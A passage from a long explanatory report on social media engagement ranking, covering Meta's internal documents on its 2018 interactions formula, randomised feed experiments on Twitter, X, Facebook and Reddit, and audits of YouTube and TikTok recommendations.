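Mosseri told the Los Angeles jury that it was "really hard to imagine any instance where prioritizing safety isn't good for revenue", in testimony reported by Fortune (2026). But Instagram's staff had already tested hidden like counts, which they designed partly to relieve pressure on teenagers, and estimated a 1% loss of revenue. Mosseri may still be right over a longer period than a test can cover.

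### The dispute over Facebook's 2018 formula

The best-documented conflict between a target and its stated purpose involves the "meaningful social interactions" formula, which Facebook introduced in 2018 in the name of well-being. Hagey and Horwitz obtained internal documents showing that staff soon had doubts. Data scientists wrote that the approach had "unhealthy side effects on important slices of public content", meaning politics and news. One Polish party told Facebook's researchers that the change had caused its posts to go from half negative to 80% negative.

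Employees proposed several ways to weaken the formula's effects. One, called "Sparing Sharing", would have reduced the influence of hyperactive users, who share and comment far more than others. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2020 that Zuckerberg approved it but cut its strength by 80%. When Coons asked about the proposal, Meta did not discuss it by name, but described its work to protect the 2020 election and said it wanted the feed to represent the whole community "and not only individuals excessively sharing lots of content".

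In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, brought Zuckerberg a proposal to remove the extra points for posts likely to travel down long chains of reshares. Facebook did this for civic and health posts. Stepanov told colleagues that Zuckerberg was open to testing it more widely, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook had adopted MSI, its interactions metric, two years earlier to make the feed healthier, but now would not ship a change that served this aim if it lowered MSI by much.

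Facebook's defence was that people will exploit any ranking rule. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told the *Journal* that this was why the company had an integrity team to track down such problems. Facebook also kept revising the formula. It cut the angry reaction's weight to zero in September 2020. In August 2021, about sixteen months after Stepanov's meeting, it said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

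Someone who knew only the metric would have predicted most of this. Facebook kept the cut to the angry reaction, which did not reduce activity, but the change to reshares threatened the target and stayed narrow. The documents support a weaker conclusion about intent. Zuckerberg knew from his staff that the formula had bad effects on political content, and he decided how much of the metric to give up to reduce them. Nothing in the published record suggests that he wanted people to be angry.

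### YouTube, TikTok and Snap

At the 2021 hearing Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, like Zuckerberg, denied that his company's algorithms were optimised to keep people engaged. YouTube had openly favoured watch time since 2012, but by 2021 its ranking also factored in satisfaction, so Pichai could fairly have said that engagement was only part of the objective.

Lawyers have also used less formal documents. According to the University of Sydney's *Meta and Google just lost a landmark social media addiction case* (2026), the evidence in the Los Angeles case included a YouTube memo that reportedly described "viewer addiction" as a goal. The phrase is damning if meant literally, but staff at entertainment companies also use "addictive" as loose praise, and two quoted words aren't enough to tell which sense the writer meant. YouTube's lawyer answered that Kaley's medical records never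 mentioned an addiction to YouTube, which doesn't explain the memo. The Markup (2026) describes slides summarising another internal discussion, according to which accounts held by minors in breach of YouTube's rules had lasted 938 days on average before detection. Slow detection might reflect low priority or a hard technical problem.

TikTok's documents state its priorities most plainly. Staff treated increasing daily active users as the goal in both the leaked guide to its recommender and the internal chat about screen-time features. TikTok calls the states' accusations misleading.

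Much less about Snap came out in court, because it settled Kaley's claims before the trial, as TikTok did. Spiegel told the Senate in 2024 that Snapchat had about 20 million teenage users in the United States, and that about 400,000 of them (2%) had linked their accounts to a parent's through its Family Center. He said that Snap advertised the tool with a banner on the profiles of users who seemed old enough to be parents. Take-up may have been low because families had to switch the tool on and few people change default settings on any platform, though parents' lack of interest may also have contributed.

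Zuckerberg and TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, could not say how many families used their companies' supervision tools, and offered to follow up. What a company regularly reports is better evidence than what an executive can recall under questioning. Meta tells investors every quarter how many people use its apps each day. At the same hearing, Senator Mazie Hirono took up a suggestion from Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, that the company's earnings reports should also include the number of teenagers who had received unwanted sexual advances. Zuckerberg replied that Meta already published a separate quarterly report on enforcing its rules. That report has included prevalence, the share of all views that go to content that breaks the rules. For hate speech, it was about 0.02% in the third quarter of 2022. This measure would miss harm from permitted content or from the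 amount of use.

### Selected evidence

Almost every internal document the public has seen came through someone arguing for a particular conclusion. Lieff Cabraser's *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief in the federal litigation, was written to persuade a judge that school districts deserve a trial. According to CBS News, Meta accused the states of relying on "selective quotes and cherry-picked documents". Meta also chooses its evidence. It decides which executives to call as witnesses, keeps most of its experiments private and, according to the school districts, ended its 2020 deactivation study after unwelcome results.

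The documents also differ in authority. In a message often quoted by lawyers and journalists, a Meta researcher wrote that Instagram "is a drug" and "We're basically pushers". The message shows that one employee saw the product this way, and perhaps that others would not have been surprised to hear it, but not that anyone set a goal or changed a feature as a result. Brian Boland, a former vice president who resigned in 2020, was better placed to know the company's priorities. In testimony quoted in the plaintiffs' brief and reported by KOAA, he said that user safety was "not something that they spend a lot of time on", but this was still a summary by someone who had left. An email from the chief executive listing next year's targets is stronger evidence than either statement, as is a rule about which changes may launch.

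A 2016 email from Zuckerberg contains no metric, but it may be the most revealing document about intent. Writing about a planned live-video product for teenagers, he said that telling their parents and teachers about the videos would "probably ruin the product from the start". He guessed that the company would "need to be very good about not notifying" them, as quoted in POLITICO's *Court filing alleges staff at social media giants compared their platforms* (2025). Teenagers have legitimate reasons to want some privacy from their parents, and an email about a plan doesn't establish what Meta later built. But the email shows that Zuckerberg foresaw a conflict between what parents might want to know and what would make the product succeed, and that he expected to put the product's success first.

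## Randomised feed experiments: engagement ranking compared with other rankings

Researchers outside the companies can randomly assign people to different feeds, much as the companies do in their own A/B tests, so they don't have to rely on those tests or on leaked documents.

Most of these experiments concern politics. Their main measure is affective polarisation, which is how much people dislike supporters of the other party, whatever they think of its policies. Researchers usually ask people to rate each party's supporters on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). They report many results in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much people normally differ. A rise of 0.1 SD would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

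### How outsiders change a feed

Researchers can ask the platform to change the feed. The change then works on phones as well as computers, draws on every post on the platform, and leaves a full record of what people did. But the company has to agree to the test, and it controls what else changes in the feed during the test.

Researchers can use a browser extension to reorder a feed without the platform's permission. When someone opens the site, the extension intercepts the posts that the platform sends and passes them to the researchers' server. Software there scores the posts, and the extension displays them in a new order, all within a few seconds. Extensions work only in desktop browsers, although most people use social media on phones. The extensions also start from posts that the platform's ranking has already picked. Volunteers are hard to find too. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026),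 in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, contacted more than 250,000 people and spent over $400,000 on recruitment to get 9,386 participants.

On X, researchers can also use the platform's own settings. In 2023, users could choose between an algorithmic feed ("For you") and a chronological one ("Following"), so researchers could pay a random half of their participants to stay on each feed. This tests the real algorithm, but participants may switch back when researchers aren't checking.

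### Twitter: angrier tweets that readers did not want

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared two feeds for each of 806 American Twitter users (*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025). They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person and the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order. The table gives the difference between engagement ranking and chronological order.

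| Outcome | Difference (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Hostility to a rival political group | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |

Chance alone would produce differences as large as those in the first five rows in fewer than one in a thousand studies. The two satisfaction results are less certain, because chance would produce them in about one in 45 studies for all tweets and one in 200 for political tweets. The gap in expressed anger was larger for political tweets, at 0.75 standard deviations.

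Twitter's own A/B tests had shown that people spent more time on the engagement-ranked feed. A company that judged the feed by time alone would have considered it a success, even though readers wanted its political tweets less than the tweets they would have seen in date order. Defenders of engagement ranking can point to the result for all tweets, which favours it only slightly.

The study looked at single tweets at one point in time. Participants carefully rated tweets they might normally have scrolled past, and they were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The algorithm also influenced the chronological feed, because people often follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them.

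### Facebook and Instagram in 2020: no change in attitudes

Disliking the other side slightly more after reading one tweet does not necessarily lead to a lasting change in attitudes. To test for lasting effects, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta during the 2020 US election campaign to move randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed. They measured attitudes between two weeks and three months after the start. According to the summary by Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, the switch substantially changed the political content people saw and reduced their use of both platforms, but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Other experiments with Meta that removed reshared posts or demoted posts from like-minded sources also found no detectable effect on attitudes.

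Critics, including Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, object that the experiment did not compare the chronological feed with Facebook's usual ranked feed, because the company had emergency measures in force around the election to limit misinformation. If those measures made the ranked feed calmer, the experiment would understate the effects of Facebook's normal ranking.

The experiment is still valid despite the objection, because users were randomly assigned to feeds that still differed a great deal. But the objection limits the conclusion to the ranking Facebook used that autumn. How much this matters depends on how long the measures lasted and whether they also improved the chronological feed, for instance by removing posts. The objection also shows the main weakness of working with a platform, which is that the company can change the comparison feed partway through the experiment.

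### X in 2023: switching the algorithm on and off

Almost everyone in the Meta experiment had been using a ranked feed for years, so the researchers could test only the effect of removing algorithmic ranking. Gauthier and colleagues tested both adding and removing it on X in the summer of 2023. They assigned 4,965 active American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Before the study, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed and 3,759 the algorithmic one. Among participants whose settings the researchers could check, 89% were on the feed they had been assigned.

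The algorithm changed the opinions of people who were new to it:

| Outcome | Effect of switching the algorithm on (SD) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | 0.03 to 0.25 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | 0.02 to 0.20 |
| View that investigations of Donald Trump were unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | 0.03 to 0.21 |

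Among users who switched to the algorithmic feed, 41% had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Neither party loyalty nor affective polarisation changed detectably. Switching the algorithm off had no clear effect on any political attitude, much as in the Meta experiment.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. The algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted traditional news media, and some users began following conservative activists. Other users who switched to the chronological feed still saw posts from accounts they had discovered through the algorithm. If they are right, an experiment that only switches an algorithm off can show no effect even if the algorithm changed people's views years earlier.

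The direct evidence for this is limited. Only 556 of the people who started on the chronological feed let the researchers check whom they followed. Among them, the share following any conservative account was 3.7 percentage points higher for those who had switched to the algorithmic feed, a difference of about ten people. The two starting groups also differed in other ways, because people who started on the chronological feed had deliberately avoided the default. Such people may simply react more strongly to an algorithm.

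The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that opinions on current issues changed while party loyalty did not because political identity takes longer than a few weeks to shift. The experiment tested X's algorithm as a whole, so it can't show that the algorithm's engagement terms caused the rightward shift. An earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company, which counts against his ownership as an alternative explanation.

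### Moving hostile posts up or down

A chronological feed changes the whole mix of posts people see, including how many are about football or friends. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, changed only people's exposure to hostile political posts. In the summer of 2024, they used a browser extension to re-rank the X feeds of American Democrats and Republicans. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as contempt for the other party's supporters or approval of political violence, and classed the post as hostile if it had at least four. Such posts made up about 11% of what participants saw.

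The study lasted ten days. After three days of normal use, half the participants saw changed feeds for the remaining seven. Of the 1,256 people who finished, 727 were in an experiment that pushed hostile posts far down the feed and 529 were in one that added more of them.

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Change in hostile posts seen | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party (degrees) | +2.1 (0.2 to 4.1) | −2.5 (−4.8 to −0.2) |
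| Anger while scrolling (0–100 scale) | −5.1 (−7.7 to −2.4) | +5.1 (2.1 to 8.2) |

In a survey after the experiment, participants' emotions, including anger, no longer differed clearly between groups, but the difference in warmth remained. Piccardi and colleagues did not test whether it lasted beyond the next day. They equate two degrees with about three years of the long-term rise in American polarisation, which makes a small shift on a 100-degree scale sound larger than it is.

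The first experiment moved an average of 85 hostile posts a day down each participant's feed, and the second added about 11. The medians were much lower, at 22 and about 5. Surprisingly, the smaller change had as large an effect. The added posts may have had a stronger effect because they came from other participants' feeds and agreed with the reader's politics. But the uncertainty ranges are wide enough that the true effects of the two experiments could differ considerably.

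The 2024 version of the paper reported no clear change in visits, time spent, likes or reposts. But ScienceBlog and The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* report that in the version published in *Science* in 2025, people shown fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts. ScienceBlog adds that they engaged at a slightly higher rate with the posts they did see. The drop in time and likes fits an earlier field experiment in which Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic posts. Stray and colleagues cite that experiment as causal evidence that toxic content draws more engagement.

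### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

A week-long experiment on one platform is weak evidence of what would happen if a company changed its feed permanently. Stray and colleagues therefore tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X simultaneously, from September 2024 to February 2025. They selected three of the rankings through a competition judged by academics and chose the other two themselves. Each participant saw either one of the five rankings on every platform they used or the platforms' normal rankings.

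- **Uprank Bridging** reorders posts and comments by six qualities: reasoning, personal stories, shared interests, compassion, respect and curiosity.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** does the same but subtracts points for insults, threats, fearmongering and moral outrage, among other things.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaces the most political fifth of the feed, mainly with posts that defy expectations, such as a Democratic politician opposing reparations for slavery.
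- **Diverse Approval** replaces political posts with ones that a language model expects both average Republicans and average Democrats to find valuable, interesting and engaging.
- **Add News** inserts stories from 95 reliable outlets across the political spectrum, up to 15% of the feed.

The second of these has a formula that resembles a platform's own, except that it contains no predictions of what the user will do:

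score = C − ½M − ½T

C is the average of the six constructive qualities, M measures manipulative content such as fearmongering and stereotyping, and T measures toxicity such as insults and threats. Software rates each from 0 to 1. With invented ratings, a thoughtful post might have C = 0.6, M = 0.2 and T = 0.1, for a score of 0.45. A furious but well-argued post might have C = 0.6, M = 0.8 and T = 0.6, for a score of −0.1. Uprank Bridging alone would rank the two equally. On average, both rankings moved posts by about 30% of the list's length, or 15 places in a list of 50.

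#### Effects on polarisation

Across all five rankings, an index of affective polarisation fell by 0.027 SD (95% range roughly 0.003 to 0.051), enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to the 49th. The index combines thermometer ratings of warmth towards each side with how comfortable people are having friends in each party. On the thermometer ratings alone, the gap between people's own side and the other side shrank by 1.5 degrees from an average of about 40, but this narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

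Stray and colleagues describe the 1.5-degree change as similar to the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found. But the 2.1 degrees is a change in warmth towards the other party, while part of the 1.5-degree change came from people cooling slightly towards their own.

The researchers registered ten main outcomes in advance. If none of the rankings had any effect and the outcomes were independent, there would still be about a 40% chance that at least one result would be significant at the 5% level. All five rankings' estimates point towards less polarisation, which is some reassurance. People also became slightly more trusting of others in general, by 1.7 points out of 100. The researchers found no clear effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for political violence.

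Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. An index of those experiences, which covers things like whether people had learned something useful or seen something bad for the world, fell by 0.038 SD, mostly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Those rankings bring in posts from accounts that people don't follow, and a post chosen because it contradicts a reader's assumptions may be unpleasant to read. However, Add News was also one of the two rankings that clearly reduced polarisation.

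#### Effects on time spent

Stray and colleagues report that active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook (about 7%) and 0.20 on Reddit (about 11%), and rose by 0.32 on X (about 11%). Average active time was only about 5.6 minutes a day on Facebook, 1.8 on Reddit and 3.0 on X, because many participants did not use all three sites and the extension counted only desktop use.

The paper presents these figures as averages for all five rankings, but its tables give the same figures for the two bridging rankings alone, so the headline figures may describe only those two. A simple average of the five separate results is −0.29 minutes on Facebook, −0.12 on Reddit and +0.13 on X. The pattern is the same, but the rise on X is much smaller.

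| Ranking | Polarisation (SD, with 95% margin) | Facebook (min/day) | Reddit (min/day) | X (min/day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 ± 0.037 | −0.30 | −0.19 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042 ± 0.033 | −0.37† | −0.22† | +0.48† |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 ± 0.037 | −0.46† | −0.14 | +0.36† |
| Add News | −0.044 ± 0.033 | −0.38† | −0.04 | +0.19 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 ± 0.035 | +0.06 | +0.01 | −0.51† |

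† Statistically significant at the 5% level.

Adding the penalty for toxic posts to Uprank Bridging seems to have helped on both counts on X, although the two rankings' effects on polarisation are too close to tell apart. People who received the combined ranking also took about 0.5 more actions a day on X, such as liking or sharing posts, from an average of 2. X's normal ranking was therefore not maximising either the time these users spent on X or their activity there. Stray and colleagues conclude that researchers can't assume that, on every platform, any further gain for society must harm the business.

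The result for Facebook is closer to what critics would expect. Four of the five rankings reduced time there, three of them clearly. Facebook has weakened a filter when sessions fell, so it might well reject a 0.04 SD improvement in polarisation if it reduced time spent by 7%. The extension could not measure whether people made up the lost time on their phones.

### Why re-ranking costs less than a chronological feed

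How much engagement falls depends heavily on how much of the platform's ranking is kept. *Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2026) cites falls in time spent of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram when Meta tested near-chronological feeds in 2020. It also reports that a group of users whom Twitter kept on a chronological feed long-term saw about 38% fewer posts a day in late 2021. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, by contrast, total time across the three platforms fell by about 2% with the two bridging rankings, a change not clearly different from zero.

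One likely reason is that the extensions' bridging rankings only reordered posts that engagement ranking had already selected. The platform had picked the 50 or so posts it predicted each person would find most engaging, so someone interested in gardening still got posts about gardening. A chronological feed drops both the selection and the order, so it loses the useful part of personalisation as well as the part that promotes hostility.

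The small losses are encouraging for anyone who wants platforms to demote hostile posts, but they do not show that losses would stay small if a company stopped predicting engagement. A feed that also used compassion or reasoning to choose which posts to rank could be much duller, and none of these experiments tested one. Even the rankings that added new posts kept most of the platform's selection.

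### Ranking by what people say they want

All five rankings in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge serve goals that researchers chose. Milli and colleagues instead simulated a feed based on users' stated preferences, keeping the ten tweets that each participant most wanted to see out of the roughly twenty they had rated. These tweets were less angry, less partisan and less hostile than those selected by Twitter's engagement ranking, and they made readers happier.

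However, the new feed contained fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side, but about as many attacks on the other side as the engagement-ranked feed. Readers may sincerely want a feed that attacks only their opponents. Their feelings about the two parties did not differ clearly between the two feeds.

Milli and colleagues partly solved the problem by changing how the feed broke ties between tweets with the same rating. Ties were common because participants could answer only yes, no or indifferent, and the first version of the feed broke them at random. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more from their own side. But half of the available tweets had come from the engagement ranking. A platform choosing from millions of posts might find civil posts from the other side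 that people would welcome.

#### Choosing values in advance

Asking about individual posts has practical limits, since nobody wants to rate hundreds of them and the answers may not carry over to new ones. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, asked people about general values instead. They used a list of 19 from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including achievement, pleasure and caring. A language model judges how strongly each post expresses each value, the user sets a weight for each, and the system ranks posts by the weighted total:

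score = sum over values of (user's weight × strength of that value in the post)

The arithmetic is that of an engagement formula, with values in place of predicted actions.

In two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, participants could tell a feed ranked by their chosen values from X's normal order, though this became harder as they combined more values. Across 188 feeds, the two orders were almost unrelated. Their average Kendall's τ was 0.06, which means they agreed on which of two posts should rank higher about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. People's chosen values therefore give a platform information that it can't get from engagement alone, but recognising a feed doesn't show that people would be better off after six months of using it.

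In a small study, *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) asked 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 to build a news feed for a fictional person. Participants valued accuracy and diversity but balanced these against entertainment and relevance, and they rated the results as more satisfying than a feed designed to maximise engagement. The study included only people who had chosen low-quality posts in a mock feed after saying they wanted high-quality ones, so it can't show how common this gap is. Participants were also designing a feed for someone else, which is easier than sticking to one themselves.

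El Malki and colleagues built Bonsai, a system that turns a plain-language description of a feed into sources and rules on Bluesky, a social network that lets outside developers supply feeds. Fifteen people who used it over several weeks found relevant posts and avoided toxic ones, but some struggled with the effort of specifying what they wanted. Participants' comments suggested a role for both feeds they designed and feeds based on engagement.

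#### Who would choose

Economists often distrust stated preferences because people may give answers that sound good and then behave differently. Value-based feeds don't solve this problem, since someone can ask for caring posts and then ignore them. They do help with the practical objection that survey answers are scarce, because a language model can score every post without waiting for anyone to rate it.

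The objection that a platform would be imposing its own values has no technical answer. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues say that platforms, communities or individual users could set the weights, and warn that companies or governments might use the same method to force values on people. Letting users set the weights reduces that danger, but few people change a default, as the option to hide like counts showed. Whoever sets the default weights would in practice choose for nearly everyone.

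User control and social benefit can also conflict. When people in the study by Milli and colleagues chose individual tweets, they ended up with fewer from the other political side. When Stray and colleagues gave people balanced news they had not asked for, polarisation fell, but people also rated the experience lower. A platform that wants to reduce hostility may therefore have to override some of its users' stated preferences as well as their clicks. Engagement ranking also favours some kinds of content over others, but it lets a company attribute the result to its users.

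### Why the experiments disagree

Some of the apparent disagreement comes from sample size. Gauthier and colleagues found no effect of X's algorithm on affective polarisation, but only 1,206 people took part in their test of switching it on. A test that small could easily miss a change of 0.03 SD, which Stray and colleagues needed thousands of participants to detect. Both studies are consistent with a true effect of that size.

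Whether an experiment finds that feeds affect politics also depends on which outcome the researchers measured. People react to an angry tweet at once, but the effect on their mood may be gone by the next day. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, seeing fewer hostile posts warmed people's feelings by 3.2 degrees when a question appeared in the feed, and by 2.1 degrees in the survey afterwards. Opinions about a politician in the news may shift within weeks, even if party loyalty takes years to change.

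Studies also start from different feeds. Someone who turns off algorithmic ranking after years of following the accounts it suggested still follows those accounts. Facebook was operating under emergency rules in autumn 2020, and X in 2023 differed from Twitter a year earlier. Replacing a ranked feed with a chronological one may remove some hostile posts and add others. Piccardi and colleagues targeted hostile posts directly, so they had a better chance of finding an effect.

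Longer studies don't necessarily find larger effects. Six months of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge changed attitudes no more than a week of moving hostile posts on X. The shorter study recruited only people with a fair amount of politics in their feeds and removed nearly all the hostile posts, so it changed their feeds much more. Stray and colleagues argue that users adjust to a new ranking over about three months, which would make the six-month study's smaller estimate a better guide to the effect of a permanent change.

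Experiments of this kind don't change the network around the user. If a few thousand people receive calmer feeds, their friends still share the same posts, and a politician who gains followers through insults has no reason to stop insulting people. Stray and colleagues expect larger benefits if a platform changed everyone's feed, partly because less polarised people share less polarising material. That is plausible, but the effect could also shrink as people learned to write hostile posts that the software would score as compassionate. Comparing individuals within one network can't show which would happen, because both groups still see what the rest of the platform's users choose to post.

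## Audits of running systems and changes in what creators make

Researchers who can't change a feed can still record what it shows. In a sock-puppet audit, software runs fake accounts that watch a scripted series of videos and logs what the platform recommends. In a browsing-data study, real people donate their viewing histories or install a browser extension that records what they see.

Fake accounts follow recommendations mechanically, so an audit that uses them shows where the recommendations lead but not how many people follow them there. Watch histories donated by users record what people really watched, but Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias* explains that they can't separate what users wanted from what the algorithm offered. Researchers can see which recommendations people ignored only if a browser extension saves those too.

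Audits also go out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reran earlier TikTok audits after three years and got significantly different results. It also found signs that the recommender had sometimes not responded to deliberate actions by the audit's fake accounts, and that following someone through TikTok's website had no effect even for ordinary users. An auditor might therefore see no response to an action because TikTok never registered it.

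### The charge against YouTube

In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote that YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". Critics argued that extreme videos hold attention, so a system built to increase watch time would lead people from ordinary political clips to conspiracy theories and white nationalism. Recommendations accounted for about 70% of viewing. Journalists found people who said this "rabbit hole" had upended their lives.

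YouTube changed its recommender in 2019. It later said people were spending 70% less time watching borderline videos recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. The main studies of the dispute use data from after the change, so they can't show whether Tufekci was right in 2018.

### A hundred thousand fake viewers

Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, trained 100,000 sock puppets. Each watched 30 seconds of each of 100 political videos from one of five groups, ranging from very left to very right. It then recorded its homepage and followed the "up next" recommendation 20 times in a row.

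The researchers scored a video's slant by looking at who shared it on Twitter. They counted the well-known left-wing (L) and right-wing (R) accounts that those people followed:

slant = (R − L) / (R + L)

A score of −1 means that the sharers followed only the left-wing accounts, and +1 only the right-wing ones.

YouTube often recommended videos that matched the puppets' politics. The first video on the homepage was very right-wing for 65.5% of the very-right puppets and very left-wing for 58% of the very-left ones. But the videos hardly became more extreme as the puppets followed recommendations. The average slant of the very left-wing videos that very-left puppets watched moved from −0.75 to −0.79, and the equivalent figure on the right moved from +0.77 to +0.79. A preprint of the study, *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022), had reported slightly larger shifts and called the recommendations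 "increasingly radical". The published version reports no meaningful increase in extremity.

The published paper does report a rise in recommendations from channels that earlier researchers had listed as problematic, from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth. These rates are low, but they add up over a long trail, and 36% of puppets received at least one such recommendation. If each recommendation had an independent 2% chance of being problematic, about a third of 20-video trails would include one. The list is also broad, covering socialist and religious conservative channels as well as QAnon and white nationalist ones.

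### What real viewers did

Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, recorded the browsing of 1,181 Americans in the second half of 2020. Their browser extension saved the recommendations beside each video and whether the viewer subscribed to the channel. They used experts' lists to identify "extremist" channels, such as that of the former Ku Klux Klan leader David Duke, and "alternative" channels, of which Joe Rogan's was the most prominent.

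Only 15% of participants watched anything from an alternative channel, and only 6% watched anything from an extremist one. Just 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. About half of the views of both kinds of channel followed a visit to another site, such as a search engine or social network.

The researchers then counted rabbit holes, adding one condition at a time.

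| Condition | Share of video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Viewer follows a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The channel is of a more extreme type than the last one | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The viewer doesn't subscribe to it | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The viewer subscribes to no channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

One visit in 10,000 is very few, but 3% of YouTube's roughly 250 million American users would be 7.5 million people. Most of them probably watched little more extremist content, since non-subscribers who saw any averaged about two seconds of it a week.

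Chen and colleagues call their count a lower bound. The last two conditions exclude existing subscribers, some of whom may have discovered the channels through recommendations before 2019. Experiments that switch off X's algorithm can also miss the effects of earlier recommendations.

### Separating the recommender from the viewer

A viewer who watches increasingly partisan videos may be following recommendations or seeking them out. To separate these explanations, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, combined real viewing histories with fake accounts. They chose 125 histories from a large panel of American desktop users, deliberately including many from heavy viewers of far-right channels, and ran four bots on each.

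1. **Learning.** All four bots watch the same 60 videos that the real person watched, so YouTube has the same information about each.
2. **Observation.** One bot goes on to watch the person's next 60 videos. The other three follow only recommendations: the top one in the sidebar, a random one from the sidebar, or a random one from the homepage.
3. **Comparison.** The researchers subtract the average partisanship of each recommendation-following bot's videos from that of the real person's videos.

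Suppose the person's next 60 videos average 0.15 on a scale where higher numbers are further right, and the bot that follows the top recommendation averages 0.10. The researchers would attribute the extra 0.05 to the person's own preference. If the bot averaged 0.20, they would conclude that the recommender was pushing towards the right.

On average, all three kinds of recommendation led to less partisan viewing than the real person's. The difference was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. In a second experiment, bots switched from far-right to moderate videos. Far-right videos almost disappeared from the sidebar after the bots had watched about 30 moderate ones, but a few remained on the homepage after 90.

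The design is a big improvement on running a puppet without a baseline, but it doesn't fully isolate preference. The real people had chosen their videos on YouTube, partly from its recommendations, so their viewing already reflected some of the recommender's influence. The bots picked recommendations by fixed rules, whereas a committed partisan might always choose the most partisan item in the sidebar. The experiment also compressed months of viewing into two or three days.

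### Amplified compared with what?

Haroon and colleagues found that YouTube recommends agreeable videos to partisans, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that it moderates what partisans watch. These results are compatible. If far-right videos make up 1% of uploads, 20% of one viewer's recommendations and 40% of what that viewer watches, their share of recommendations is 20 times their share of uploads but half their share of viewing. A critic could cite the first ratio as evidence of amplification, and YouTube could cite the second as evidence of moderation.

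The evidence from after 2019 therefore counts against the claim that recommendations routinely turn moderates into extremists. YouTube may still have helped extremist channels keep an audience. When people were already watching an extremist channel, 41% of the recommendations beside the video led to another extremist one.

### TikTok, Instagram and YouTube Shorts

TikTok depends less on subscriptions and searches, so its recommender has more control over what people see. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, ran 323 week-long tests on phones that appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. Most accounts watched up to 400 videos favouring either Democrats or Republicans, then watched recommended videos for six days. The Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content agreeing with their side than the Democratic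 accounts did. Attacks on an account's own party made up 14.2% of the partisan videos shown to Democratic accounts and 5.8% of those shown to Republican ones.

The researchers built 48 models of what TikTok would recommend if it used only public metrics such as likes, comments and views, and the actual skew was larger than the models predicted. Engagement could still be the cause, because TikTok's formula also counts viewing time, which outsiders can't see. The training videos also came from different kinds of channels. Eight of the 12 Democratic channels belonged to politicians, while the Republican ones more often belonged to independent creators.

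A later study, *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026), found a lean in the other direction. It trained four accounts equally on left- and right-leaning American politics in January 2026, and 85–90% of the political videos they then received leaned left. Four accounts over nine days are much weaker evidence than the election audit's 323 runs, and the news had changed since the election. YouTube audits also disagree. Haroon and colleagues found a tilt to the right, while *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* reports that its team's 2023 audit of YouTube found a tilt to the left.

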